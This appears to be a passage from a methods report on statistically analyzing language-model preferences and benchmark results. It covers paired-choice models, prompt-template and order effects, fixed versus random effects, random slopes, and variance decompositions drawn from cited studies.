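In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) analyze a benchmark in which three language models each answered 25 questions about the programming language R three times. Each answer was scored as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Using a random effect for each question, they estimated that Claude 4 Sonnet's log-odds of a higher score exceeded GPT-4.1's by 0.55, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 1.18. They used the R package *ordinal* (R-universe, 2026), which also accepts crossed random effects, such as item and template. The package approximates the likelihood because the exact value involves an integral over the random effects that has no simple formula.

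### Paired choices

When a prompt offers two items, the answer depends on both. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, each item i has a utility uᵢ, and

logit P(i over j) = uᵢ − uⱼ

If the sonnet has a utility of 1, the menu 0 and the ledger −1, the language model chooses the sonnet over the menu 73% of the time and over the ledger 88% of the time. Adding 10 to all three utilities changes neither figure. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that only differences between utilities have a definite value, so analysts usually make the utilities sum to zero. A utility of zero therefore does not mean the language model is indifferent to a task, and forced choices cannot show whether it likes any of the tasks.

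Thurstone's 1927 model draws a score for each item from a normal distribution in every comparison, and the item with the higher score wins. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted this model to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and fixed the standard deviation of every score at 1. On that scale, an item whose average score is one point higher wins 76% of the time. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated a separate variance for each outcome, so outcomes that the language model judges inconsistently can have a wider spread. If the comparisons use several wordings, though, that variance combines chance with the effects of wording, which a mixed-effects model is supposed to separate.

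The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure, but its fluctuations follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which has variance π²/6. The difference between two such fluctuations has a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, the 3.29 from before. In a Thurstone model whose fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the difference is 2. Because these noise variances differ, anyone computing shares of variance needs to know which model produced the components.

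### The part of the wording that cancels

To add templates, let each item have its own departure in each template, wᵢₜ, and let each template have an order bias, oₜ, which favors the option listed first. If i comes first,

logit P(i over j, template t) = uᵢ − uⱼ + (wᵢₜ − wⱼₜ) + oₜ

All three terms can be random effects, each with its own variance. If the language model generally favors the first option across templates, the average of oₜ is a fixed effect.

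The equation has no term for a template that makes every item equally more attractive, because the effect cancels. If template t raises every utility by bₜ, the difference is (uᵢ + bₜ) − (uⱼ + bₜ) = uᵢ − uⱼ. The "delighted" wording that raised every rating by 6 points would therefore have no effect on a forced choice. Buchanan and Foster make the same point about the scores inside the language model, where a shift common to the whole prompt drops out of every comparison between its options. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each language model's utility depend on features of the user's prompt, such as its length. A feature that raised all the utilities equally would not change people's votes between language models.

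So wording can affect a forced choice only through item-by-template effects and order bias. A template might also sharpen or blunt every preference, but that is an item-by-template effect proportional to the item's utility. For example, a template with a slope of 1.5 turns uᵢ into 1.5uᵢ, which is the same as setting wᵢₜ to 0.5uᵢ. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) allow for this kind of scaling in people in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*. They turned clinicians' ratings of answer options into pairs and gave each clinician an offset and a slope that multiplies all the utility differences.

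In one pair, the sonnet has a utility of 0.8 and the ledger has a utility of −0.4, a difference of 1.2. In template 1, the wording adds 0.2 to the sonnet's utility and subtracts 0.1 from the ledger's, and there is no order bias. In template 2, the wording subtracts 0.3 from the sonnet's utility and adds 0.4 to the ledger's, and the option listed first gains 0.5.

| Template | Listed first | Utility difference | Wording | Order | Log-odds for the sonnet | Chance of the sonnet |
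|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sonnet | 1.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | ledger | 1.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 2 | sonnet | 1.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | ledger | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% |

If template 2 also raises both utilities by 2, the sonnet's utility is 2 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.5 and the ledger's is 2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.0. The gap is still 0.5, and the last two rows stay the same.

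With both orders, the researcher can separate preference from order bias within template 2. Half the sum of the two log-odds, (1.0 + 0)/2 = 0.5, is the preference in that wording, and half the difference, also 0.5, is the order bias. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 61.6%, slightly less than the 62.2% that corresponds to log-odds of 0.5, because the conversion from log-odds to percentages is not linear.

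When the data are choices, the item variance and the item-by-template variance count twice because each comparison contains two items. Suppose the item variance is 1, the item-by-template variance is 0.25 and the order-bias variance is 0.25, with no average order bias. The logistic noise has variance 3.29, so the total for a random pair is 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 3.29 = 6.04. Items account for 33% of it, item-by-template effects for 8%, order bias for 4% and noise for 54%. A study of ratings from the same language model might report a large template component without contradicting these results, because a template effect shared by both items cancels in a comparison.

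### Pairs that share an item

A set of 50 tasks yields 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. The sonnet's utility enters both its comparison with the ledger and its comparison with the menu. If the two comparisons use the same template, they also share that wording's effect on the sonnet's score. With the variances above, and with the sonnet listed first both times, the two hidden scores share 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 of their 6.04 units of variance, a correlation of 0.25. If a wording happens to raise the sonnet's score, the sonnet will win against many other tasks, and an analysis that treats those wins as independent will understate the uncertainty.

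Blumer and colleagues limited this overlap by arranging their 200 items in a random cycle and comparing only neighbors, so each item appears in exactly two pairs. Their tests count each pair once, which removes the dependence among the 100 answers about a pair, but neighboring pairs still share an item. Among three random numbers in a row on the cycle, the middle one is the largest or the smallest two times out of three, and any special preference for it then pushes the results of both its pairs in the same direction. The 200 pairs therefore probably carry slightly less information than 200 independent ones, which hardly matters for an effect as large as the preference for larger numbers.

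The cycle is a poor design for estimating the utilities of single items. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires a connected network of comparisons, and a cycle is barely connected. Two names on opposite sides of it are linked by two chains of 100 comparisons each. If every comparison has the same standard error, the estimated difference between those two names has a standard error about seven times as large.

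The mixed model handles shared items by giving the sonnet the same utility in every pair that contains it. The previous section's notation, `(1 | item)`, can't express this because it assigns one item to each row, and a paired choice involves two. Fang and colleagues get around this by writing the Bradley-Terry model as a logistic regression with one column for each item. In the row for a pair (i, j), the column for item i contains +1, the column for item j contains −1, and the rest contain 0.

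No set of utilities can reproduce a true cycle, in which a language model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles in seven language models whose weights anyone can download. Each model compared every pair among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. In moral dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

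Item-by-template effects could produce cycles like this one if a researcher pooled several templates, because each template would have its own ranking. But Chawla and colleagues still found significant inconsistency within a single wording and order, for every language model on every task. They propose that a language model switches among several consistent rankings, and a mixture of Bradley-Terry models often predicted new answers better than a single one. This does not explain Gemma 4 31B's inconsistencies on three of the four tasks, where the fitted mixture had only one ranking. A simpler remedy is to add a random effect for each pair. This measures how far the choices depart from any ranking and stops the regression from forcing them into one, though it does not explain where the cycles come from.

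### Answers that never vary

Language models often give the same answer every time. If the sonnet beats the ledger in 20 samples out of 20, the likelihood of the data is p²⁰, which keeps rising as p approaches 1, so the best-fitting log-odds are infinite. Statisticians call this separation, and it is routine at temperature zero. In a Bradley-Terry model, it also happens when one item beats every opponent every time, or when one group of items always beats the rest. Software may stop at a huge estimate with a huge standard error, and a careless reader may mistake that estimate for an enormous preference.

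A prior solves the mathematical problem. It is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data arrive. If the prior for the log-odds is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the most probable value after 20 wins in 20 samples is 2.7, or 94%. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.8, or 98%. Both answers are reasonable. A language model that picks the sonnet 95% of the time will produce 20 wins in 20 samples in about 36% of attempts. The data are therefore compatible with 95% and every higher figure, so the estimate depends largely on the prior.

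A random effect does the same job, with the advantage that the other items determine its spread. If most pairs in the study are close contests, a 20–0 result probably overstates the gap, and the regression shrinks it strongly. When nearly every pair is 20–0 or 0–20, the data show only that the spread is large, and the estimated variance component depends heavily on the prior.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the agents either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which draws each cell's success probability from a distribution that can pile up near 0 and 1, predicted the data better than an ordinary logistic model. The logistic model had an effect for each task but none for each cell. A cell-level random effect might have closed much of the gap, so the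 result is best taken as a warning against leaving out interactions.

### Using the probabilities instead of the choices

If the software exposes token probabilities, a researcher can avoid separation by recording how close each choice was. Each token's probability comes from a raw score, or logit. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token is the same as adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and picking the token with the highest total. The Bradley-Terry model describes choices in the same way, but its scores are hidden, and here they can be observed. If the answer is a single token, A or B, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature.

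The researcher can then return to the linear mixed model of the previous section and use the paired-choice equation to model the log-odds. One reading per prompt is enough because there is no sampling noise. Any variation that the utilities, wordings and order biases don't explain is a real departure for that pair in that template, not chance. The researcher can also now distinguish a pair with a choice probability of 95% from one at 99.99%, even if both came out 20–0 when sampled.

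The log-odds scale may exaggerate differences between very confident choices. On this scale, the step from 99% to 99.99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 99%. A few extremely confident cells can therefore dominate the variance components, even though the difference would be hard to notice in sampled answers. Computing the variance shares on the probability scale as well is a useful check.

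Probabilities on rating scales have a related problem. Licht and colleagues averaged the numbers from 1 to 9, weighting each by its probability, and the averages agreed better with human judgments than the language models' direct ratings or scores from paired comparisons did. However, larger models tended to put nearly all their probability on one number, which makes the weighted average hardly different from the single answer.

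Even an exact score may not reflect a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently, and all of them avoided risk. But moving an option on the list could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. If option A always comes first, its score also mixes the effect of position with any general preference for the letter. Chawla and colleagues used random labels to separate the two effects.

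### Fitting the models with HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, released HiBayES, a Python package for this kind of analysis, alongside the paper by Luettgau and colleagues. HiBayES works on logs from Inspect, the institute's own testing software. The user specifies a hierarchical regression and a prior for each quantity. The package then draws thousands of plausible sets of values from the posterior, the distribution that combines the priors with the data. It reports a range for every effect and variance, and diagnostics that help show whether the sampling converged.

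Luettgau and colleagues analyzed benchmark scores, but the examples in the HiBayES package include the models needed for preference data. *Skewed Score Analysis* covers language models that grade model answers. These grades are judgments of quality, not preferences. The package has a built-in ordinal model for ratings from 0 to 10. Adding an interaction between the grader and the model that wrote the answer improved the predictions, and graders favored their own output. A second example uses pairs and records whether the grader chose the first-listed answer, so the regression's intercept is the average order bias. Users can supply other models as Python code, so they could also fit the equation with uᵢ, wᵢₜ and oₜ.

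The case for the Bayesian approach is weakest when data are plentiful. Kuhn and Couch fitted their ordinal model both ways and estimated the advantage of Claude 4 Sonnet over GPT-4.1 as 0.548 by maximum likelihood and 0.552 with priors. The Bayesian fit did let them state the result more plainly, as a 92.3% probability that Claude was better.

The benefit is larger with few answers per cell, because partial pooling (the same shrinkage as in the previous section) uses information from the other cells to estimate each one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend partial pooling when there are fewer than 20 answers per evaluation. Their demonstration had ten attempts per task but 165 tasks, so it is evidence about having few answers, not few levels.

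Studies of wording often have few levels. With three templates, restricted maximum likelihood may estimate the template variance as exactly zero, while the posterior covers a range of positive values, which better reflects the uncertainty. But the upper end of that range depends partly on the prior. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compared two domains, coding and reasoning, and gave the standard deviation between them a prior with 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The domains were much further apart than that, at 47% and 84% correct, and thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With two templates and ten answers each, the same prior would pull the two estimates almost together, and wording would appear to hardly matter. A researcher with few templates should choose a wider prior and repeat the analysis with another to check whether the conclusion holds.

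## Which factors should be treated as samples from a larger population?

Suppose a language model rates creative tasks 8 points higher than administrative tasks on a scale of 0 to 100, in a study with ten tasks of each kind, five templates and four samples per cell. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the researcher wants to make a claim about these twenty tasks in these five wordings, or about creative and administrative tasks in general, in any reasonable wording. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including the population that quantity refers to. Treating a factor as a fixed effect limits the estimand to the levels in the study, while treating it as a random effect extends the estimand to the population those levels came from.

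The choice changes the standard error for the same data. In the illustrative study, the variance components are 100 for items, 60 for item-by-template and 224 for noise. Suppose also that some templates favor creative tasks more than others do, so the gap between the two kinds of task has a standard deviation of 5 points across templates.

| Claim about | Variance of the estimated gap | Standard error | Size of the 8-point gap |
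|---|---|---|---|
| these tasks, these templates | 2.24 | 1.5 | 5.3 standard errors |
| these tasks, any template | 2.24 + 2.4 + 5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| any tasks, these templates | 2.24 + 2.4 + 20 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| any tasks, any template | 2.24 + 2.4 + 5 + 20 | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Noise contributes 2 × 224/200 = 2.24 to the variance of the estimated gap, the interaction 2 × 60/50 = 2.4, the varying gap 25/5 = 5 and the items 2 × 100/10 = 20. We can be confident in the result for these particular tasks and wordings, but for the general claim that "the model prefers creative work", the gap is 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

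### The fixed-effect fallacy

Coleman illustrated this problem for psychologists of language in 1964 with a thought experiment that Herbert Clark made famous in his 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". One experimenter believes that people type nouns faster than verbs, and another believes the opposite. In fact there is no difference. Each draws a short list of nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on it. By chance, the first list contains easy nouns and the second contains easy verbs, so each experimenter gets a statistically significant result supporting their belief. Testing more people makes them both more certain, because the error is in the word lists. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the rate of false positives could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

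Clark's remedy was min F′, which tests whether an effect generalizes to new people and new words at once. It is often much stricter than a test across people alone. In lecture slides on the debate, Schuurman (2011) gives an example of an effect that was significant across people and marginal across words, but had a p-value of 0.195 by min F′.

Raaijmakers and colleagues objected in 1999 that this remedy assumes random, independent sampling of words, whereas experimenters often match words carefully across conditions, which removes much of the bias. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post that extends the problem to faces, voices and pictures, also argues that ignoring the problem is not always an error. Pairing each creative task with an administrative one of similar length and difficulty would shrink the item contribution, which is 20 in the table.

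Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, applied Clark's argument to language models. They gave GPT-4 lists of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times one of them appeared. With lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. When the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra" and the question came first, it was right 29.6% of the time. Each condition had 500 trials, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that this margin is a lower bound, because it leaves out the variation between wordings and between words. They measured accuracy in a model released in 2023, not preferences, but their finding that people are poor judges of which changes "should make no difference" applies to preference prompts too.

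Treating materials as random can also undermine a published result. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, turned 100 school math questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. It tested 25 language models, found that accuracy fell on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models with a random effect for each of the 100 questions, which accounts for the similarity among the 5,000 variants that came from the same question. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models, even without a correction for testing 20 of them.

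### Two kinds of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the distinction in its guidance on AI testing, published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

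Suppose a study has 100 pairs of tasks, each with one creative and one administrative task, and no task appears twice. The language model always picks the creative task in 60 pairs, never picks it in 20, and picks it half the time in the other 20. Its estimated preference for creative tasks is 70%, both for these 100 pairs and for the larger population of pairs they were sampled from, but the estimate for the larger population is more uncertain.

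For these 100 pairs, the only uncertainty comes from the 20 undecided ones, since the other 80 would come out the same way again. With one sample per pair, the standard error is √(20 × 0.25)/100, or 2.2 percentage points. To generalize to other pairs of this kind, the researcher must also account for the chance selection of pairs for the study, which raises the standard error to √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. Ten samples per pair reduce the standard error for these 100 pairs to 0.7 points, but the standard error for pairs in general falls only to 4.1 and would stay at or above 4 however many samples were taken per pair.

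Many evaluators use the formula behind the 4.6 without saying which accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on its website, explains that the resulting interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, and that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that a logistic mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging but required more assumptions.

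The mixed model can also show how two datasets with the same average differ. The language models in the NIST study averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. They were more consistent on each question, but varied more from question to question, when solving word problems about simple tables than when judging whether arguments were logically valid. Similarly, an 83% preference for creative tasks might mean that a model chooses firmly in every pair but picks the other task in some of them, or that it leans mildly toward the creative task in every pair. These two cases would lead to different predictions about a new pair.

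Whether item effects should be fixed or random depends on how the list of items came about. If a company offers users twelve kinds of task and wants to know which ones its model favors, those twelve are the whole population and the item effect is fixed. If the researcher thought up twelve creative tasks as examples, the claim is about creative tasks in general and the item effect should be random. But examples that come easily to mind are not a random sample, and a mixed-effects model cannot correct for the omission of tasks the researcher didn't think of.

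### When a paraphrase asks a different question

A random effect for templates assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any answers, the researcher has no reason to expect one template to differ from another in a known direction. The templates must also be wordings of the same question, or their variance will mix the effects of wording and meaning.

Messing requires prompt variants to share the same task or scoring rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. He treats a switch to step-by-step reasoning or to another output format as a separate factor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four prompt variants accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy. Messing excluded a fifth variant because it broke the rule on answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off,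 and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

Researchers should not exclude a template because of its results. If they drop every wording that gives unusual answers, they will find that wording hardly matters, even if it matters a lot. A better test is whether a person could answer two wordings differently without contradicting themselves. Two of the wordings in Blumer and colleagues ask which name the model would "champion" and which it would "personally fancy". Someone could fancy one name and champion another, perhaps because it belongs to a friend, so part of the variation between those templates may come from differences in meaning.

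The same set of wordings also shows how hard it is to name the population. Strictly, they are a sample of what one language model writes when asked for ten paraphrases of one plain question. This population is narrow in that every version derives from the same sentence, but it may also be too wide, because a model that must produce ten different versions will use unusual verbs. It probably differs from the questions that users type and from the prompts that other research teams would have written. Researchers who want to generalize to other teams' prompts would do better to collect some.

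Variants generated by a program can also differ systematically from the original questions. Długosz and colleagues found that the new GSM-Symbolic questions contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for number size, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The variants were not exchangeable with the originals, for a reason unrelated to memorized wording.

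Some changes of wording alter how firmly the model has to commit to an answer. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 failed when asked whether a character knew something, but succeeded when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know it. Lin attributes the failure to an unwillingness to commit without high certainty. "Do you prefer the sonnet?" and "Which would you lean toward?" may differ in the same way. A researcher who wants to use both types of question can treat the type as a fixed effect and include several wordings of each type as random effects.

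### Personas and languages

Personas are random if the study draws them from a larger collection to describe how much personas matter in general. They are fixed if the researcher cares about particular ones, such as the persona a company has given its assistant. In either case, the condition with no persona needs separate treatment because it is the model's ordinary state and so is not exchangeable with personas like "a retired accountant" and "a ship's captain". A fixed effect can compare it with the average persona, while a random effect describes the spread among the personas.

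Researchers disagree about whether to treat languages as samples from a larger population. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models and people inflect invented words, uses a fixed effect for each language. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, uses random effects for language and for the combination of language and model. It also includes a fixed contrast between languages with a lot of available training text and languages with little.

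That contrast is there because languages are clearly not exchangeable. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested seven language models on knowledge and reasoning questions in 63 languages. The average score rose from 0.42 for the languages with the fewest digital resources to 0.70 for those with the most. They gave languages a random effect but added predictors such as resources, script, language family and distance from English. The predictors accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. The random effect then describes only the remaining differences between languages, which are more plausibly exchangeable. The same approach would suit preferences, although they may not vary with a language's resources as accuracy does. English needs particular care because one very unusual language can change the whole decomposition.

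### Models and temperature

Messing treats the language model as a fixed effect because researchers usually choose models on purpose and don't want to generalize to a population of models. This is the natural choice for most comparisons, such as whether one company's model likes creative tasks more than another's.

"Language models prefer larger numbers", however, is a claim about language models in general, so variation between models is part of its uncertainty, which is a reason to treat models as a sample. Uppadhyay and colleagues give models a random effect but treat benchmarks as fixed, though others might regard the benchmarks as a sample too. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies generalizability theory to a leaderboard of benchmark scores and treats nearly every factor as random, including the architecture, the contributor who submitted the model and the choices made in tuning and deployment.

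The seven models in *DEPART* are a weak sample of a larger population. They come from four providers, three of which supplied two models each. Models from one provider are likely to share training data and methods, so the seven may provide only as much information as four or five independent ones. Researchers also tend to pick well-known models, and the population keeps changing as companies release new ones. It is usually safer to treat a handful of models as fixed, report each one separately and say how many showed the effect. A random effect makes more sense with dozens of models from many developers.

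The confidence interval must match the choice of which factors to treat as samples. Messing says he treats models as fixed, but his standard error formula includes variance for generalizing to new judging models. He acknowledges that the resulting 95% interval is too wide for a fixed panel of judges, and that it covered the true value 99% to 100% of the time in simulations.

Temperature is the easiest factor to classify. It should be a fixed effect, and Messing compares it to a dose, since researchers choose its value and aren't trying to generalize to a population of temperatures. A fixed effect captures a change in the average answer, but temperature mainly changes the noise, so a study with several temperatures should also estimate the noise variance separately for each one. Studies also need to report the temperature clearly. Ball and colleagues give theirs as 0.7 in one sentence and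 0.9 in another.

An interaction between a fixed factor and a random one is random. If the templates are a sample, so are their particular effects on each model.

### Random slopes

In the opening example, some templates favored creative tasks more than others did. An ordinary random effect for template, called a random intercept, can't represent this because it moves all ratings up or down together. A random slope gives each template its own gap between creative and administrative tasks. In lme4, the researcher writes:

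`rating ~ kind + (1 + kind | template) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:template)`

The `kind` inside the template bracket specifies the random slope. Items can't have a slope for `kind`, because each task has only one kind, creative or administrative.

Leaving out the slope causes false positives. Suppose that for the twenty tasks in the example, the true gap averaged over all reasonable templates is zero. A regression without the slope treats the variation in the gap across templates as item-by-template variation that is independent across tasks and so averages out. It gives a significant result in about 16% of studies instead of the intended 5%. With 100 tasks of each kind, the figure rises to about 56%, because the extra tasks shrink the estimated standard error even though the study still has only five templates.

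In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argued that researchers testing a hypothesis should fit the maximal model, which includes a random slope for every effect of interest that the design allows. They supported this with simulated experiments that varied the number of items, whether each item appeared in both conditions, and whether the effect was real. According to *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, a later methods paper, maximal models did well on both false positives and power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

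The rule is harder to apply to interactions, such as whether two language models differ in their gap between creative and administrative tasks. Barr and colleagues advised including a slope for an interaction only if each unit appears in every combination of the factors. Each item is a task of only one kind, so on this advice items need no slope for the interaction. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, later called this guideline technically correct but inadequate. A particular creative task may suit one language model better than the other, and a few such tasks can create an apparent difference between the models' gaps. Items therefore still need a random slope for the language model.

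Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argued in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* against always fitting the maximal model, because doing so can reduce power. The size of the loss depends on the number of templates. In effect, the maximal analysis computes the gap separately in each of the five templates and compares the average with the spread of the five gaps. Five numbers give a poor estimate of their own spread, so the average must be 2.78 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. If the true gap were 8 points in every template, this analysis would detect it 79% of the time, while the analysis without the slope would detect it 96% of the time.

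Critics of the maximal rule also point out that complicated models often fail to converge, meaning that the software can't settle on an answer. They say this happens because the data are too thin to support so many variance components, and that changing the algorithm or adding weak priors doesn't solve it. They propose a parsimonious model, which keeps only the random effects that the data support. The study of invented words similarly added slopes for language within items after finding that they improved the fit.

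The parsimonious approach can fail in a small study, which may be unable to tell whether a slope is needed. With five templates, a slope with a standard deviation of 5 points can easily look like zero, and dropping it raises the false positive rate back to 16%. Długosz and colleagues used a regression with only random intercepts, but they resampled whole question templates 2,000 times and refitted it each time, so the differences between templates still widened the intervals. Their earlier analysis, without resampling, had found significant changes in two more models. One of those fits was degenerate, so the missing slope may explain only part of the difference between the two analyses.

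The dispute matters less for preference studies than it did for psycholinguistics because adding a template, unlike adding a participant, takes almost no time or money. With twenty templates, the maximal analysis needs a gap of 2.09 standard errors, close to the usual 1.96, so researchers can include the slope and lose little power.

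## How much do items, prompt templates and repeated sampling contribute?

The components in the illustrative study are invented, so they don't show how much wording matters to a real model. The most direct evidence comes from choices that have no right answer. Blumer and colleagues used three sets of items: 200 random numbers from 0 to 999, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names in the 2020 US census, and about 200 fictional city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote. They tested each set with the design described earlier (about 200 pairs, both orders, 50 questions) at temperature 1, with one answer per cell.

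### Preferences that survive rewording

To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers computed the win rate of each preference, such as the preference for larger numbers, separately for each of the 50 questions. These win rates would differ a little even if wording made no difference, because each comes from at most 400 answers. With 400 answers, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points (√(0.25/400)). They then used Levene's test to compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 21 plotted preferences varied across questions by more than chance (p < 0.001). Across 14 combinations of model and item set, the test was significant at the 5% level in all but two, Gemini 3 Flash on numbers and on names.

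Many preferences still kept their direction. All five models favored whichever name was more common among babies born in 2020, in 65% to 75% of comparisons, and names more common in 1960 won only 34% to 42% of the time. Among city names, those of ancient cities, mythological places and places from the video game The Sims 4 beat the others under essentially every wording, while names based on chess and medieval trades lost. Temperature also had little effect, moving the win rate of the larger number by at most five points in the three models tested at 0.1, 0.7 and 1.

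Other tendencies depended on the question or on the items. Asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the name or city that came first in the alphabet, or the smaller number, which reverses its usual preference for larger numbers. That wording is arguably a different question, not a paraphrase. Order bias changed with the items. GPT-5 Mini, which had almost none for names, chose the first-listed option 48% of the time for numbers and 39% for cities. Questions phrased as commands seemed to favor the first-listed option, but only three of the 50 are commands, so this pattern is tentative. There is better evidence that some wordings have stable effects, because a question that pushed the model toward the first-listed name tended to do the same for cities.

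Wording also affected how consistent the choices were. In an older dataset that compared every possible pair, Blumer and colleagues estimated the smallest share of comparisons they would have to reverse to make all the choices fit one ranking. For numbers, this share was 0.2% with the "put first" question and about a third with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" For names, it was between 10% and 28%, apart from one outlier. Taking the majority choice across the 50 questions for each comparison lowered the share for names to 7%, which suggests that the questions measured a shared ranking with noise. For numbers, the share was still 17% after the majority vote, so different wordings probably produce different rankings.

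### What the preference components measure

Blumer and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model with crossed random effects for question and pair. The shares for two of their models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Items | Question | Pair | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | numbers | 19.5% | 9.9% | 70.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | names | 6.7% | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cities | 16.2% | 17.0% | 66.8% |
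| Gemini 3 Flash | numbers | 3.6% | 13.4% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | names | 5.0% | 16.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | cities | 1.3% | 27.7% | 71.0% |

Across all 14 combinations, the question accounts for 1.3% to 19.5% of the variance, the pair for 3.2% to 42.2% and the residual for 51.1% to 92.0%. The paper labels the residual as noise, but because each cell has only one answer, the residual also contains the pair-by-question interaction. Changes in the items' order caused by question wording would therefore count as noise.

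The shares of variance attributed to pairs look too small for such strong preferences. Gemini 3 Flash chose the larger number 78% of the time. If the regression had recorded whether the model chose an arbitrarily picked member of each pair, win rates would lie at least 0.28 from an even split on average. The variance between pairs would then be at least 0.28², or 0.078, but the published figure is 0.005.

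The published total variances range from 0.037 to 0.068, far below the 0.25 variance of a single choice between two equally likely options, so the regression probably averaged the two orders of each pair. The share of times the model chose the first-listed option is an outcome compatible with all 14 rows. A model that picks the same item in both orders scores exactly one half on this measure, so a firm preference adds nothing to the variance. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time, which implies a variance of at least 0.058 on this measure, and its published total is 0.061.

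The paper's appendix does not define the win rate, so this is an inference. If it is right, the table describes order bias. The 19.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on numbers would mean that its tendency to choose the first-listed number had a standard deviation of about 10 points across wordings. The effect of wording on which item the model prefers would appear only in the per-question win rates and the consistency figures above. That would not make the preferences weaker, but the pair shares are not a reliable measure of how much items matter.

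### Decompositions of other outcomes

The other decompositions concern creativity, knowledge, safety judgments and fairness scores, not preferences.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 12 models listed uses for a plastic bottle. The researchers drew 100 samples for each of 10 prompts, and an automated scorer rated the originality of each response from 1 to 5. Prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality, the choice of model 40.9%, the model-by-prompt interaction 12.1% and repeated sampling 10.6%. For the number of ideas in a response, prompts explained 4.2% of the variance, the choice of model 51.3% and repeated sampling 33.7%.

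Messing reports much smaller effects of wording. On 200 MMLU questions, items accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy and the prompt terms for 2.7%. He also had a panel of three AI judges decide whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between items in the same hazard category for 20.8%, and the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

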